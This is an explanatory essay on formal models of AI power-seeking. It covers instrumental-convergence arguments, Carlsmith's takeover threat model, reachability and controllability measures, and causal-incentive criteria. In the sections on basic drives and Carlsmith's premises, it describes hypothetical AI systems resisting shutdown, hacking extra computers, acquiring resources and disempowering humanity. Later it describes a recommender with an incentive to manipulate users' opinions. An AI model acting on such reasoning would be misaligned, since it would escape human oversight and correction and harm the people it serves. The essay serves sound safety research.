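# Causal control as a model of power-seeking

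## What it means for an agent to control its environment

Power-seeking is behaviour by which an agent gains or keeps the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. AI safety researchers study it because they worry that capable AI systems with very different goals might all seek power. One way to make the idea precise is to treat power as causal control, so that an agent has more power when its actions can change more of the features of the world that determine what happens next.

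In everyday terms, a person gains control by becoming able to do more to the world later, even if the world looks no different at the time. Someone who finds the key to a storeroom, for example, can then move, use or wreck what is inside, which the locked door had prevented. The password to a bank account gives a similar kind of control, as does an ally who will make a phone call on request.

### Agents, variables and interventions

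An agent is a system that chooses its actions because of what they will bring about. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues from the Causal Incentives Working Group, a research team, use the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn. He has a choice (sprinkler on or off), the choice has consequences (greener grass), and he makes it for the sake of those consequences. We can test the last part by replacing the lawn with a grass that needs less water. Mr Jones will then water less, while a sprinkler on a timer would run as before.

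Researchers disagree about where agency begins. MacDermott and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree and say that even a thermostat has a little. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, excludes thermostats, forest fires and balls that roll downhill because none of them plans with a model of the world. The disagreement matters little for measuring control, since anyone can work out what a thermostat's settings affect. It matters more for predicting whether a system will seek control, because the usual argument that it will assumes the system can foresee how control would be useful.

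A variable is any feature of the world that can take different values, such as whether a door is locked. An agent controls a variable when its actions can change the variable's value or the probabilities of its values. Mr Jones fully controls the sprinkler but only partly controls the colour of the grass, which also depends on rain. How much control he has also depends on which variables the modeller includes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around the garden.

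An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues introduce causal models with the example of rain making grass green. Green grass is evidence of recent rain, but painting the grass green, which is an intervention on its colour, does not affect the weather. Claims about control are claims about the effects of interventions. A good forecaster's announcements reliably coincide with rain, but the forecaster does not control the rain, because changing the announcements would not change the weather.

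### States, policies and rewards

Much of the mathematics describes the world as a series of moments. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment. In chess, the state gives the position of every piece, whose turn it is and which special moves remain legal. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's action in each situation, such as "water whenever the grass looks brown". A reward is a number that scores a state for the agent, such as 1 when a delivery robot has just handed over a parcel and 0 otherwise.

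The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1. An agent multiplies a reward's value by γ for each step the reward is delayed, so an agent with a low γ strongly prefers earlier rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 after one step of delay and 8.1 after two.

A Markov decision process puts these pieces together. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, and the probabilities depend only on the current state and the current action. Take the delivery robot in an unreliable lift. The states are the floors, and pressing "up" raises the robot one floor with probability 0.95 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.05, whatever floors it visited earlier. As Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the standard setting, the agent follows an endless path through a finite set of states and tries to make the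 discounted sum of its rewards as large as possible:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s₀ is the agent's starting state, s₁ is the next state, and R(s) is the reward in state s. Tarsney prefers a simpler set-up for his own argument, a finite tree of choices and chance events in which only the final outcomes have utilities (numbers for how much the agent wants them).

### Ability, authority and possession

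"Power" is a contested word. It can mean the ability to bring about outcomes, which philosophers call power-to. For this use, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) cites Thomas Hobbes's definition of a person's power as his present means to some future apparent good. It can also mean authority over other people, or power-over. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. People also speak of power as a possession that someone can have more or less of, like money. Susan Moller Okin, a liberal feminist, counted it among the goods that families divide unfairly between husbands and wives. Iris Marion Young objected that power is a relation that exists only in action, so nobody can distribute it like a stock of goods.

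The formal work starts from what an agent is able to do. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. On that reading, a resource counts as power only to the extent that it lets its owner do something. A key gives its owner no power once someone has changed the lock. Authority is a special case of control, because other people's choices are variables too. An employer who can change what an employee does tomorrow controls one of those variables.

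Steven Lukes came to treat power-over as one form of power-to, but Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that the two are different meanings of the word and that no single account should cover both. Lukes had earlier objected that describing power as an ability hides the conflict involved in exercising power over other people. That objection has some force here, because a measure of how much one agent can do doesn't show who can do less as a result.

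Another problem with Carlsmith's definition is that if power is whatever helps with most objectives, the claim that most objectives favour power is close to empty. He says himself that power is useful "almost by definition". The claim becomes informative when we ask whether a particular key, bank balance or server helps with a wide range of goals, and what the agent must give up to get it. Exact measures would help answer these questions, and researchers have proposed several. Some are based on the information an agent's actions carry into the future, and others on the goals it could attain.

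### Having power, using it and seeking it

An agent can have power without using it or having sought it. A caretaker with the master key to an office block has power over the private offices even without ever opening one, and may not have sought that power, since the key came with the job. Power-seeking is acting in order to gain or keep power. A caretaker who secretly copies the key before giving it back, in order to get back in later, is seeking power, even if the copy turns out not to fit.

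An agent may seek power as a final goal, which it values for its own sake, as when a tyrant loves ruling. It may also seek power as an instrumental goal, which it values as a means to something else, as when a charity courts government ministers to get a clinic built. The worry about AI is almost entirely that it will seek power for instrumental reasons. Carlsmith grants that an AI system might come to value power for its own sake, but sets that possibility aside.

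### From basic drives to an argument about catastrophe

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They will try to improve themselves, make their goals explicit, protect those goals from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk from March 2008, makes the case with a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't play any more games, and a reason to rewrite itself, because a faster algorithm would improve all its later play. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal.

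In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He observed that most people have good instrumental reasons to fill in a tax return, but nobody has a drive to do it. His instrumental convergence thesis is that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to realise its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

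Later retellings tend to omit some of Bostrom's qualifications. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own, and one that can't easily gather resources or turn them into something useful may do better to leave them alone. Bostrom also gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that discards intelligence when it is no longer useful. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

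Tarsney notes that the concept of power plays little explicit part in either of these papers. Later writers grouped the items on the lists under "power". This makes sense because an agent that still exists has at least some power to pursue its goals, and resources, information and intelligence all add to that power.

Carlsmith then developed the idea into a full argument in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. The labels come from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

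1. Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer real power (science, hacking, political strategy), that make and carry out plans, and that understand well enough what power over people would bring them.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
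4. Power-Seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

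A model of control is most directly relevant to the Power-Seeking premise. Carlsmith reaches this premise through the claim that if an advanced system plans in pursuit of a faulty objective, we should by default expect some of its unintended behaviour to be power-seeking. He contrasts this with an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This is harmful, but the system isn't seeking more power than it already has. It would be seeking power if it hacked into more computers to plan its deliveries, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid.

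Thorstad finds the same idea in Alignment Difficulty. People defend this premise by arguing that it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help achieve. The remaining premises need other support. Whether anyone can and wants to build these systems depends on technology and economics. Disempowerment depends on how much resistance the systems meet, and Catastrophe is partly a value judgement.

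Thorstad points out a gap even in the case for the Power-Seeking premise. Showing that something would help an agent reach its goals does not show that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument's conclusion further requires that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad seems right that these are separate claims. A definition of power can show what an agent would gain from a key, but whether the agent takes it depends on everything else it wants.

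### The key example

A small example lets us compare the different measures of power on the same numbers. An agent stands outside a locked room. It can leave, which leads permanently to outcome O, or it can take a key and enter the room, which has three levers. One lever leads permanently to outcome X, one to Y and one to Z. Every action has a certain result, and the agent cannot reach O after entering the room.

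| State | What the agent can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Go off | O, for good |
| Start | Take the key | The room |
| Room | Pull a lever | X, Y or Z, for good |
| O, X, Y or Z | Nothing that changes anything | The same state again |

Adding rewards and a discount rate makes this example a Markov decision process. "Take the key, then pull the lever for Y" is a policy. The final outcome is a variable with four possible values. Taking the key lets the agent's later actions decide among three of them, but it gives up the fourth, O. O also arrives one step sooner than the others, which matters more the more impatient the agent is. No one else appears in the example, so any power the agent gains takes nothing from anyone else.

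An agent whose final goal is O leaves without the key. An agent that wants Y takes the key as a means to Y. An agent that has not yet decided between X and Z also takes the key, to keep both options open. The last two agents make the same move, so an onlooker could tell them apart only by intervening. If somebody welded the levers for X and Z in place before the agent chose, the agent that wants Y would still take the key, but the undecided agent would no longer have a reason to.

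## Reachable and controllable states

The simplest way to measure an agent's power is to list the states it can bring about. Control engineers have a precise method for finding these states, which also shows why two ways of acting on a system that look equally useful can give an agent very different amounts of control.

### Linear systems

Engineers often start with a linear system, in which each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the current values and the agent's inputs:

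x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x(t) lists the values of the n variables at time t, and u(t) lists the agent's inputs. The matrix A holds the weights for how the variables affect one another. The matrix B holds the weights for how the inputs affect the variables, with one column for each input.

In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese distinguish reachable states from controllable states. A state is reachable if some sequence of inputs takes the system there from rest, the state in which every variable is zero. A state is controllable if some sequence of inputs takes the system from that state to rest.

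The reachable and controllable states can differ when A is singular, meaning that A turns some non-zero state into zero. Lecture notes from Purdue University give an extreme case with two variables, where the system returns to rest within two steps even if the agent does nothing. Every state is therefore controllable, but an agent that starts from rest can never move the second variable away from zero. When A is not singular, the agent can reach every state from rest exactly when it can bring every state back to rest. If it can do both, it can also steer from any state to any other.

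Reachability is the better guide to power, since an agent gains little from being able to bring about what would have happened anyway. Many authors use "controllable" for the ability to steer from any state to any other, but "full control" is a less confusing name for that ability.

### Kalman's rank test

Starting from rest, the first input takes the system to Bu(0). After the second input the state is ABu(0) + Bu(1), because A carries the effect of the first input forward while the second adds its own. After k steps the state is

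x(k) = Aᵏ⁻¹Bu(0) + … + ABu(k−2) + Bu(k−1)

The agent can choose the inputs freely, so the states it can reach in k steps are exactly the weighted sums of the columns of B, AB, …, Aᵏ⁻¹B. Each extra step adds columns, but only the first n steps can add new directions, because the Cayley–Hamilton theorem implies that Aⁿ is a weighted sum of lower powers of A. So if the agent can't reach a state in n steps, it can't reach it in any larger number of steps.

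This gives Rudolf Kalman's test, which uses the rank of the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B], meaning the number of independent directions among its columns. The agent has full control if the rank is n. Otherwise, it can only reach a lower-dimensional part of the state space, such as a line within a plane.

For example, the state of a cart on a straight track has two variables, position and velocity, in that order. At each step, the velocity adds to the position and stays the same unless something changes it, so A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

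Suppose the agent can push the cart, which changes its velocity. Then B = (0, 1) and AB = (1, 1). These point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the agent has full control. For example, to get the cart to position 3 with velocity 1, the agent pushes with strength 3 and then −2. The first push gives the cart a velocity of 3, which carries it to position 3 over the next step, and the second push slows it to a velocity of 1.

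Suppose instead that the agent can shift the cart along the track without changing its velocity. Then B = (1, 0), and AB is also (1, 0), so the rank is 1. The agent can put a stationary cart anywhere on the track, but it can't set the cart rolling or stop one that is already rolling.

A new lever adds a column to B. How much control it adds depends on which variable it acts on and which levers the agent already has. An agent that can only shift the cart gains full control once it can also push it. If the agent can already push the cart, being able to shift it adds no reachable states, but lets the agent reach any state in one step instead of two. A second device for shifting the cart adds no reachable states.

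The test also assumes that inputs can have any size and either sign, which is rarely true of real levers. In an exercise by Dahleh and colleagues, the only input must stay between 0 and 1. For a large class of systems, including the cart, the states reachable from rest then all lie on one side of a line or plane. If an agent can only push the cart forwards, the cart still passes Kalman's test with rank 2, but the agent can never make it roll backwards.

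### How much effort a state takes

Full rank means that an agent can get to every state, however much effort that takes. Lall, in *Controllability and state transfer*, measures the effort by adding up the squares of the inputs. Engineers call this sum the energy, even where it has nothing to do with physical energy. The least energy depends on a matrix called the controllability Gramian. Over t steps, it is

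W(t) = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + … + Aᵗ⁻¹BBᵀ(Aᵀ)ᵗ⁻¹

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. If the agent can reach every state in t steps, the least energy that takes it from rest to x in that time is xᵀW(t)⁻¹x.

For the cart that the agent can push, W(2) has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The formula then gives 2p² − 2pv + v² as the least energy needed to reach position p with velocity v in two steps. Reaching position 1 with velocity 1 takes 1 unit of energy, because the agent can push once and let the cart roll. Reaching it with velocity 0 takes 2 units, because the agent also has to brake. Reaching it with velocity −1 takes 5 units, because the agent has to push the cart forwards and then reverse it.

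Lall also shows that having more time never increases the control effort needed to reach a state. Bringing the cart to a stop at position 1 takes 2 units of effort over two steps, 0.5 over three and about 0.012 over ten, because a gentle push is enough if the cart can coast for most of the way. In practice, an agent that can wait therefore has more power than one that has the same controls but must act quickly.

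The states an agent can reach with one unit of energy form an ellipse (an ellipsoid with more than two variables), which is long in the easy directions and short in the hard ones. The smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian corresponds to the hardest direction. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) uses this eigenvalue to measure how controllable a network is, because many networks that pass Kalman's test have states that take enormous inputs to reach. An agent with limited energy can't reach those states.

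### Steering a network from a few nodes

In a large network, such as the genes in a cell, researchers often know which components affect which others but not how strongly. In the 1970s C.-T. Lin addressed this by treating each weight in A and B as either fixed at zero or free to take any value. A network is structurally controllable if some choice of the free weights gives full control, and in that case almost every choice does.

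*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) describes the two ways in which a network can fail this condition. Either no chain of links leads from the inputs to some node, or too few nodes direct too many others. For example, if a manager can only give the same order to two employees, someone who controls the manager can change what both employees do but can't set their behaviour independently.

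*Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) shows how to find the smallest set of driver nodes, the nodes that need their own independent input. The method selects as many links as possible without letting any two start at the same node or end at the same node. Any node that no selected link points to is a driver node. A chain of nodes has only one driver node, at its head. If a hub points to three other nodes, the hub and two of the others are driver nodes, because the hub can pass an independent signal to only one of them.

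The number of drivers needed to control real networks varied widely. A single driver was enough for a 77-node network from a manufacturing company, whereas gene regulatory networks needed drivers at roughly 80 per cent of their nodes. Drivers tended not to be the best-connected nodes, so an agent that wants full control of a network can't simply take over its hubs.

A published reply, *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, objected that the 80 per cent figure seems to conflict with experiments in which biologists turned one type of cell into another. The conflict eases because full control requires the ability to put the network into every possible state, while a biologist who wants a particular type of cell needs to reach only one. Most agents are in the biologist's position, so they may need far fewer levers for their own purposes than full control requires.

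The driver counts may also be too low. Liu and Barabási point out that if every node also affects its own future value, each with its own free weight, then one input can control a linear network of any size. This is hard to believe in practice because of the energy required. When an agent drives only some of the nodes, the energy needed to move the network in the hardest direction grows roughly as e raised to the power N/D, where N is the number of nodes and D the number of drivers. For 100 nodes, this factor is about 22,000 with 10 drivers and about 150 with 20.

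According to *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks* (2022), when nodes mostly affect their neighbours, a driver's contribution to the Gramian fades with distance from the driver. A single driver therefore can't control distant nodes in practice, even if a chain of links leads to them.

### Reachable sets and visit distributions

The example with the key from the previous section is not a linear system, because its states are not quantities that can be added together. In a Markov decision process, the simplest equivalent is the reachable set, which contains every state that some policy can reach from the current one. If we count only the endings, the agent can reach one after going off and three after taking the key.

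The blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* counts endings in the same way for noughts and crosses. In one late position, all but one of the agent's moves end the game immediately, and the remaining move keeps five other final boards available.

A reachable set leaves out when the agent arrives in a state and how long it can stay there. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a more detailed description, the visit distribution. For a given policy, it assigns each state s the number

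P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …

where P(s₁ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s after one step. This number is the expected count of visits to s, with later visits discounted. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), explains visit distributions more informally as the trajectories an agent could bring about from a state.

With γ = 0.9, the key example has these visit distributions:

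| Policy | Start | Room | O | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go off | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key, then lever for X | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Key, then lever for Y | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Key, then lever for Z | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

Every row adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). A policy's value to an agent is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the reward in that state. For an agent that gets a reward of 1 at each step in O or Y, and nothing elsewhere, going off has a value of 9 and taking the key has a value of 8.1. The values differ because taking the key requires an extra step through the room, which the reachable set doesn't show.

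Turner and colleagues also give an example of two agents that differ in how long they can stay in a state. Each can move between a home state and a second state. The first agent can stay in either state for good, but the second agent has to return home immediately after each visit to the second state. Both agents can reach the same number of states, but with γ = 0.9, the first agent can give the second state a discounted visit count of 9, while the second agent can give it only about 4.7. For this reason, their theorems about which actions most goals favour compare sets of visit distributions.

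### When actions can fail

When chance is involved, Turner and colleagues count a state as reachable after an action if the agent has a nonzero probability of getting there. This definition is generous because it doesn't require the agent to control which state it reaches. Suppose each of the three levers in the key example leads to X, Y or Z with equal probability. All three endings are still reachable, but the agent can't influence which one it gets. Visit distributions do reflect this loss of control, because the three policies that take the key now have the same distribution.

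A stricter rule counts a state as reachable only if some policy brings it about with probability at least p. Suppose each lever leads to its own ending 80 per cent of the time and otherwise jams all the levers permanently. At p = 0.8, three endings are reachable after taking the key and one after going off. At p = 0.9, none are reachable after taking the key, but one is still reachable after going off because O is certain. The choice of p therefore determines which action ranks higher.

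Whether an ending counts also depends on the number of attempts. If a failed lever doesn't jam and the agent can pull it a second time, the probability of success rises to 96 per cent, and all three endings count at p = 0.9. A low threshold can count states that show little control. In the version where the levers jam, the agent ends up permanently in the jammed room with probability 0.2, so the room counts as a fourth ending at p = 0.2. Visit distributions need no threshold. With one pull at 80 per cent, the entry for the chosen ending falls from 8.1 to 6.48, and the remaining 1.62 goes to the jammed room.

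### What a count of states misses

Suppose X, Y and Z are three shades of grey paint on the wall, and O is a cure for a disease. Taking the key still leaves three endings, and going off leaves one. Almost nobody would say the key makes the agent more powerful, because the three endings hardly differ in any way anyone cares about. The rank test has the same problem because it gives a trivial variable as much weight as an important one.

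The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the agent can leave by any of three gates and the model records which gate it used, O becomes three endings and the key loses its advantage. Two descriptions of the video game Pac-Man differ in a similar way. The blog post on power-seeking assumes that every death leads to the same "game over" screen, so all deaths together make up one ending. In Turner and colleagues' version, the screen shows the final positions, which would make each way of dying a separate ending. Dying at once leaves only one ending in either version, but the second version has many more endings that involve death.

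These choices can change what an agent does. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation by Charlesworth and a different Turner, in which each agent moved to maximise the number of distinct views it could go on to have. The agents perceived their neighbours through a simple retina, so two futures counted as different only if they looked different to the agent. They formed a flock that moved in one direction. Shah and colleagues' own agents maximised a related quantity, based on how much information their actions carry into what they later sense, and split into two bands that moved in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues report that the choice of sensor matters, but the two experiments also differ in other ways, so the sensors alone may not explain the contrast.

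A state can be reachable even if the agent doesn't know how to reach it. A safe with a four-digit code has 10,000 possible combinations, and one of a thief's available policies is to enter the right one first. The open safe is therefore in the thief's reachable set, with probability 1, even if the thief doesn't know the code. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the full state and acts optimally, but they acknowledge that most real tasks don't allow full observation.

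The same difficulty arises in the key example if the levers have no labels. An agent that wants Y has to guess, so it will get Y one time in three, and it can't learn from a mistake because every ending is permanent. If somebody labels the levers, the agent is certain to get Y, but the set of reachable states stays the same.

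## Incentives to control a variable in a causal model

Unlike a list of reachable states, a causal model can include the agent's goal. This lets us work out which variables the agent has a reason to influence. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed the main framework for this in *Agent Incentives*. They wanted to predict from a system's objective and environment what it will try to influence, without having to understand how it works inside.

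### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes how a set of variables determine one another. Each variable has a structural function, which computes its value from its direct causes and one exogenous variable, which represents anything relevant that the model leaves out. All the randomness is in the exogenous variables, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine the values of all the others.

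*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), a preprint that fed into *Agent Incentives*, uses the example of a lecturer who can put a lecture online. This affects test results both directly and through attendance. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a student scores 60 if she neither attends nor has a recording. Attending adds 20 points and a recording adds 10, but she only attends if there is no recording. She therefore scores 80 if the lecture stays offline and 70 if it goes online. Illness could also keep her at home, and would enter the model through the exogenous variable for attendance.

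In a causal model, an intervention replaces a variable's structural function with a constant. A soft intervention replaces the function with another, such as "attend whenever you are well".

The framework also needs a less common operation, the nested counterfactual, which passes on the effect of an intervention along only one path. Suppose the lecture stays offline, but the student's attendance is what it would have been if the lecture had gone online. She stays at home without a recording and scores 60. Going online therefore lowers her score by 20 points through attendance alone, but by only 10 points overall, because the recording makes up the other 10.

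A(online) denotes what attendance would be if the lecture went online, and T[A(online)] denotes what the test score would be if attendance took that value while everything else stayed as it was. In the example, A(online) is "stays at home" and T[A(online)] is 60.

### Adding an agent

To put an agent into the model, the modeller marks one variable as the agent's decision and one or more variables as its utility. The decision variable has no structural function until the agent picks a policy, which becomes that function. An optimal policy maximizes expected total utility.

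Everitt and colleagues call the full model a structural causal influence model. Its graph is a causal influence diagram, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent can observe that variable before it decides.

The key example needs a small change to fit, because the basic framework allows only one decision. Suppose for now that an agent with the key always enters the room and pulls the lever for X, so all it has to decide is whether to fetch the key. Suppose also that delay doesn't matter, and that fetching the key costs 0.1. The model has five variables:

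- D, the decision, is either "fetch" or "don't fetch".
- K is whether the agent holds the key, which it does if it fetches it.
- C is the cost, which is 0.1 if the agent fetches the key and 0 otherwise.
- F is the final outcome, which is X if the agent holds the key and O if it doesn't.
- U is the agent's utility, which is the worth of the outcome minus the cost.

The arrows form two paths from the decision to the utility: D → K → F → U and D → C → U.

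### Value of control

The value of control of a variable is how much more utility the agent could get if it could set that variable. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the example of a player who wins 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. Without seeing the coin, the player can expect to win 0.5 on average. A player who could place the coin could put it heads up, guess heads and always win 1, so the value of control is 0.5.

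For a variable V, the formula is

value of control = max E(U[g]) − max E(U)

Here g is a new structural function for V, and the agent may choose any g that uses the same inputs as the old function. The first maximum is over both the agent's policy and g, and the second is over the policy alone.

In the key example, let X be worth 1 and every other outcome 0. The agent's best option is to fetch the key, which yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If it could set K without a penalty, it would give itself the key without fetching it and get 1. The value of control is therefore 0.1, the penalty for fetching the key.

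Everitt and colleagues proved that a modeller can tell from the graph where value of control is possible, without knowing the structural functions. The modeller first deletes the arrow from any observation that carries no information about utility beyond what the decision and the other observations provide. A variable can have positive value of control exactly when a directed path still leads from it to the utility.

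To see why, suppose there is no such path. Then the variable can affect utility only through observations that the agent could ignore without loss. Whatever function the agent gave the variable, some best policy would ignore those observations and do just as well if the variable were left alone, so free control can't help the agent.

If there is a path from the variable to the utility, it is easy to choose functions that make control valuable. When the path avoids the decision, the variable can be set to 0 by default, with each later variable on the path copying the one before it and everything else constant. Changing the variable to 1 then raises the utility from 0 to 1. Paths that run through the decision need a more complicated construction, in which the variable's usual value removes information the agent needs and controlling the variable restores it.

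Everitt, Fox and colleagues of the Causal Incentives Working Group apply the criterion to Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would value control of the weather, because it affects the grass. He would also value control of the forecast, because he could make it more accurate and water accordingly. He would not value control over whether the newspaper arrives, even if he sees it before deciding, because its arrival has nothing to do with the grass.

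Value of control is too broad a guide to behaviour because it includes variables the agent cannot influence. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always benefit from making its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so. Similarly, if the key hangs out of the agent's reach, the agent can get at most 0, by staying put, so free control of the key is worth 1. That is ten times what control was worth when the agent could fetch the key, even though the agent now has no way to reach it.

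### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt and colleagues therefore defined a second concept, the instrumental control incentive, for variables that the agent can influence. It is present on V, given what the agent observes, if some alternative decision d makes the following true under every optimal policy:

E(U[V(d)] | observations) ≠ E(U | observations)

The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from its optimal decision. The left-hand side is the utility it expects in a nested counterfactual, where it still makes its optimal decision but V takes the value it would have had under d. If the two sides differ, the decision's influence on V matters to the agent's utility.

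Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent makes its decision twice. One copy of the decision affects the world only through V, and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has an incentive to control V if the first copy affects utility.

For the key, one copy determines only whether the agent holds it, and the other determines only whether the agent loses 0.1 utility. An agent that wants X fetches the key and gets a utility of 0.9. If "don't fetch" affected only whether the agent held the key, the agent would still lose 0.1 but not have the key, for a utility of −0.1. These utilities differ, so the agent has an incentive to control the key.

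The table gives the results for this version and four others. The fifth column shows the agent's utility if the key alone responded to the other choice.

| Version | Best choice | Utility | Value of control | Only the key responds | Incentive on the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only X is worth 1 | Fetch | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | Present |
| Only X is worth 1, key out of reach | Don't fetch | 0 | 1 | 0 | Absent |
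| Only X is worth 1, fetching costs 1.5 | Don't fetch | 0 | 1 | 1 | Present |
| Only O is worth 1 | Don't fetch | 1 | 0 | 0 | Present |
| X and O are both worth 1 | Don't fetch | 1 | 0 | 1 | Absent |

The agent that wants only O has an incentive on the key although it avoids the key. Holding the key would lead it to X, which it doesn't want, so its influence on the key matters a great deal. An agent that faces a penalty of 1.5 for fetching the key also has the incentive, but it leaves the key where it is because the penalty outweighs the benefit. So an instrumental control incentive shows that an agent's influence on a variable matters to it, but not that the agent will acquire anything.

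Everitt and colleagues describe the incentive as a refinement of value of control. This holds for graphs, since any graph that permits the incentive on a variable also permits positive value of control there, but it can fail for a particular agent. The agent that wants only O has the incentive even though its value of control is zero, because it can already keep away from the key without giving anything up.

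A graph permits an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through that variable to the utility. If no path leads from the decision to the variable, the decision cannot change the variable's value. If no path leads from the variable to the utility, changing the variable's value does not affect the utility. In either case, the two sides of the formula are equal.

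Conversely, if there is a path, suppose the decision is 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The agent's best decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1. If the variable behaved as though the decision had been 0, the utility would be 0.

A path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one. When X and O are both worth 1, the path through the key remains, but the agent has no incentive because it values both outcomes equally. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph permits one. The criterion is therefore most useful for ruling incentives out.

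### A recommender and its users' opinions

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect what the user clicks on. The designers want the system to match posts to the user's interests, but not to make the user more predictable by showing polarising posts.

The graph contains a path from the posts through the influenced opinions to the clicks, so the system can have an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. For example, it might get more clicks by stirring up strong emotions, if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks and can have value of control, but the system can't change them, so it can't have an instrumental control incentive on them.

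The designers can't easily stop posts from influencing opinions, but they can change the objective. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. No causal path then leads from the influenced opinions to the utility, so the system no longer has an incentive to control those opinions. It still has an incentive to control the predicted clicks, which gives it a reason to show posts the user would like.

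This only works if the predictions leave out the effects of earlier posts on the user. A model trained on long browsing sessions might learn that users click more after a run of inflammatory posts, which would bring the incentive back. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own.

Carey's thesis uses a slightly different objective, which is the clicks the user would have made after seeing inert posts that leave opinions unchanged. Nobody can observe those clicks directly, but Carey cites work by Carroll and colleagues that infers them from gradual shifts in behaviour, given some assumptions. He also reports that in a toy model by Farquhar and colleagues, an objective of this type made a recommender change its users' preferences more slowly.

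Removing a system's incentive to control a user's opinions doesn't stop it from influencing them. If the posts that best suit her present tastes also happen to make her more extreme, the system will still show them. Carey and colleagues add that, even if the graph permits no incentive to control opinions, an incentive to control a proxy for them, if there is one, could lead to the same decisions.

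Carey shows that the obvious alternative, penalising the system whenever opinions drift from some baseline, creates a new incentive to control opinions, because a path now leads from the posts through the opinions to the penalty. The system has a reason to hold opinions in place, including against other influences. Designers might want this if, for example, they are worried about content creators who push users towards extremism. But a penalty meant to limit a system's impact can give it a reason to exert more control.

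### Intended effects and side effects

An agent can have this incentive whether it wants the key or wants to stay away from it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates the two cases. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

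In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, even if he foresaw it, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

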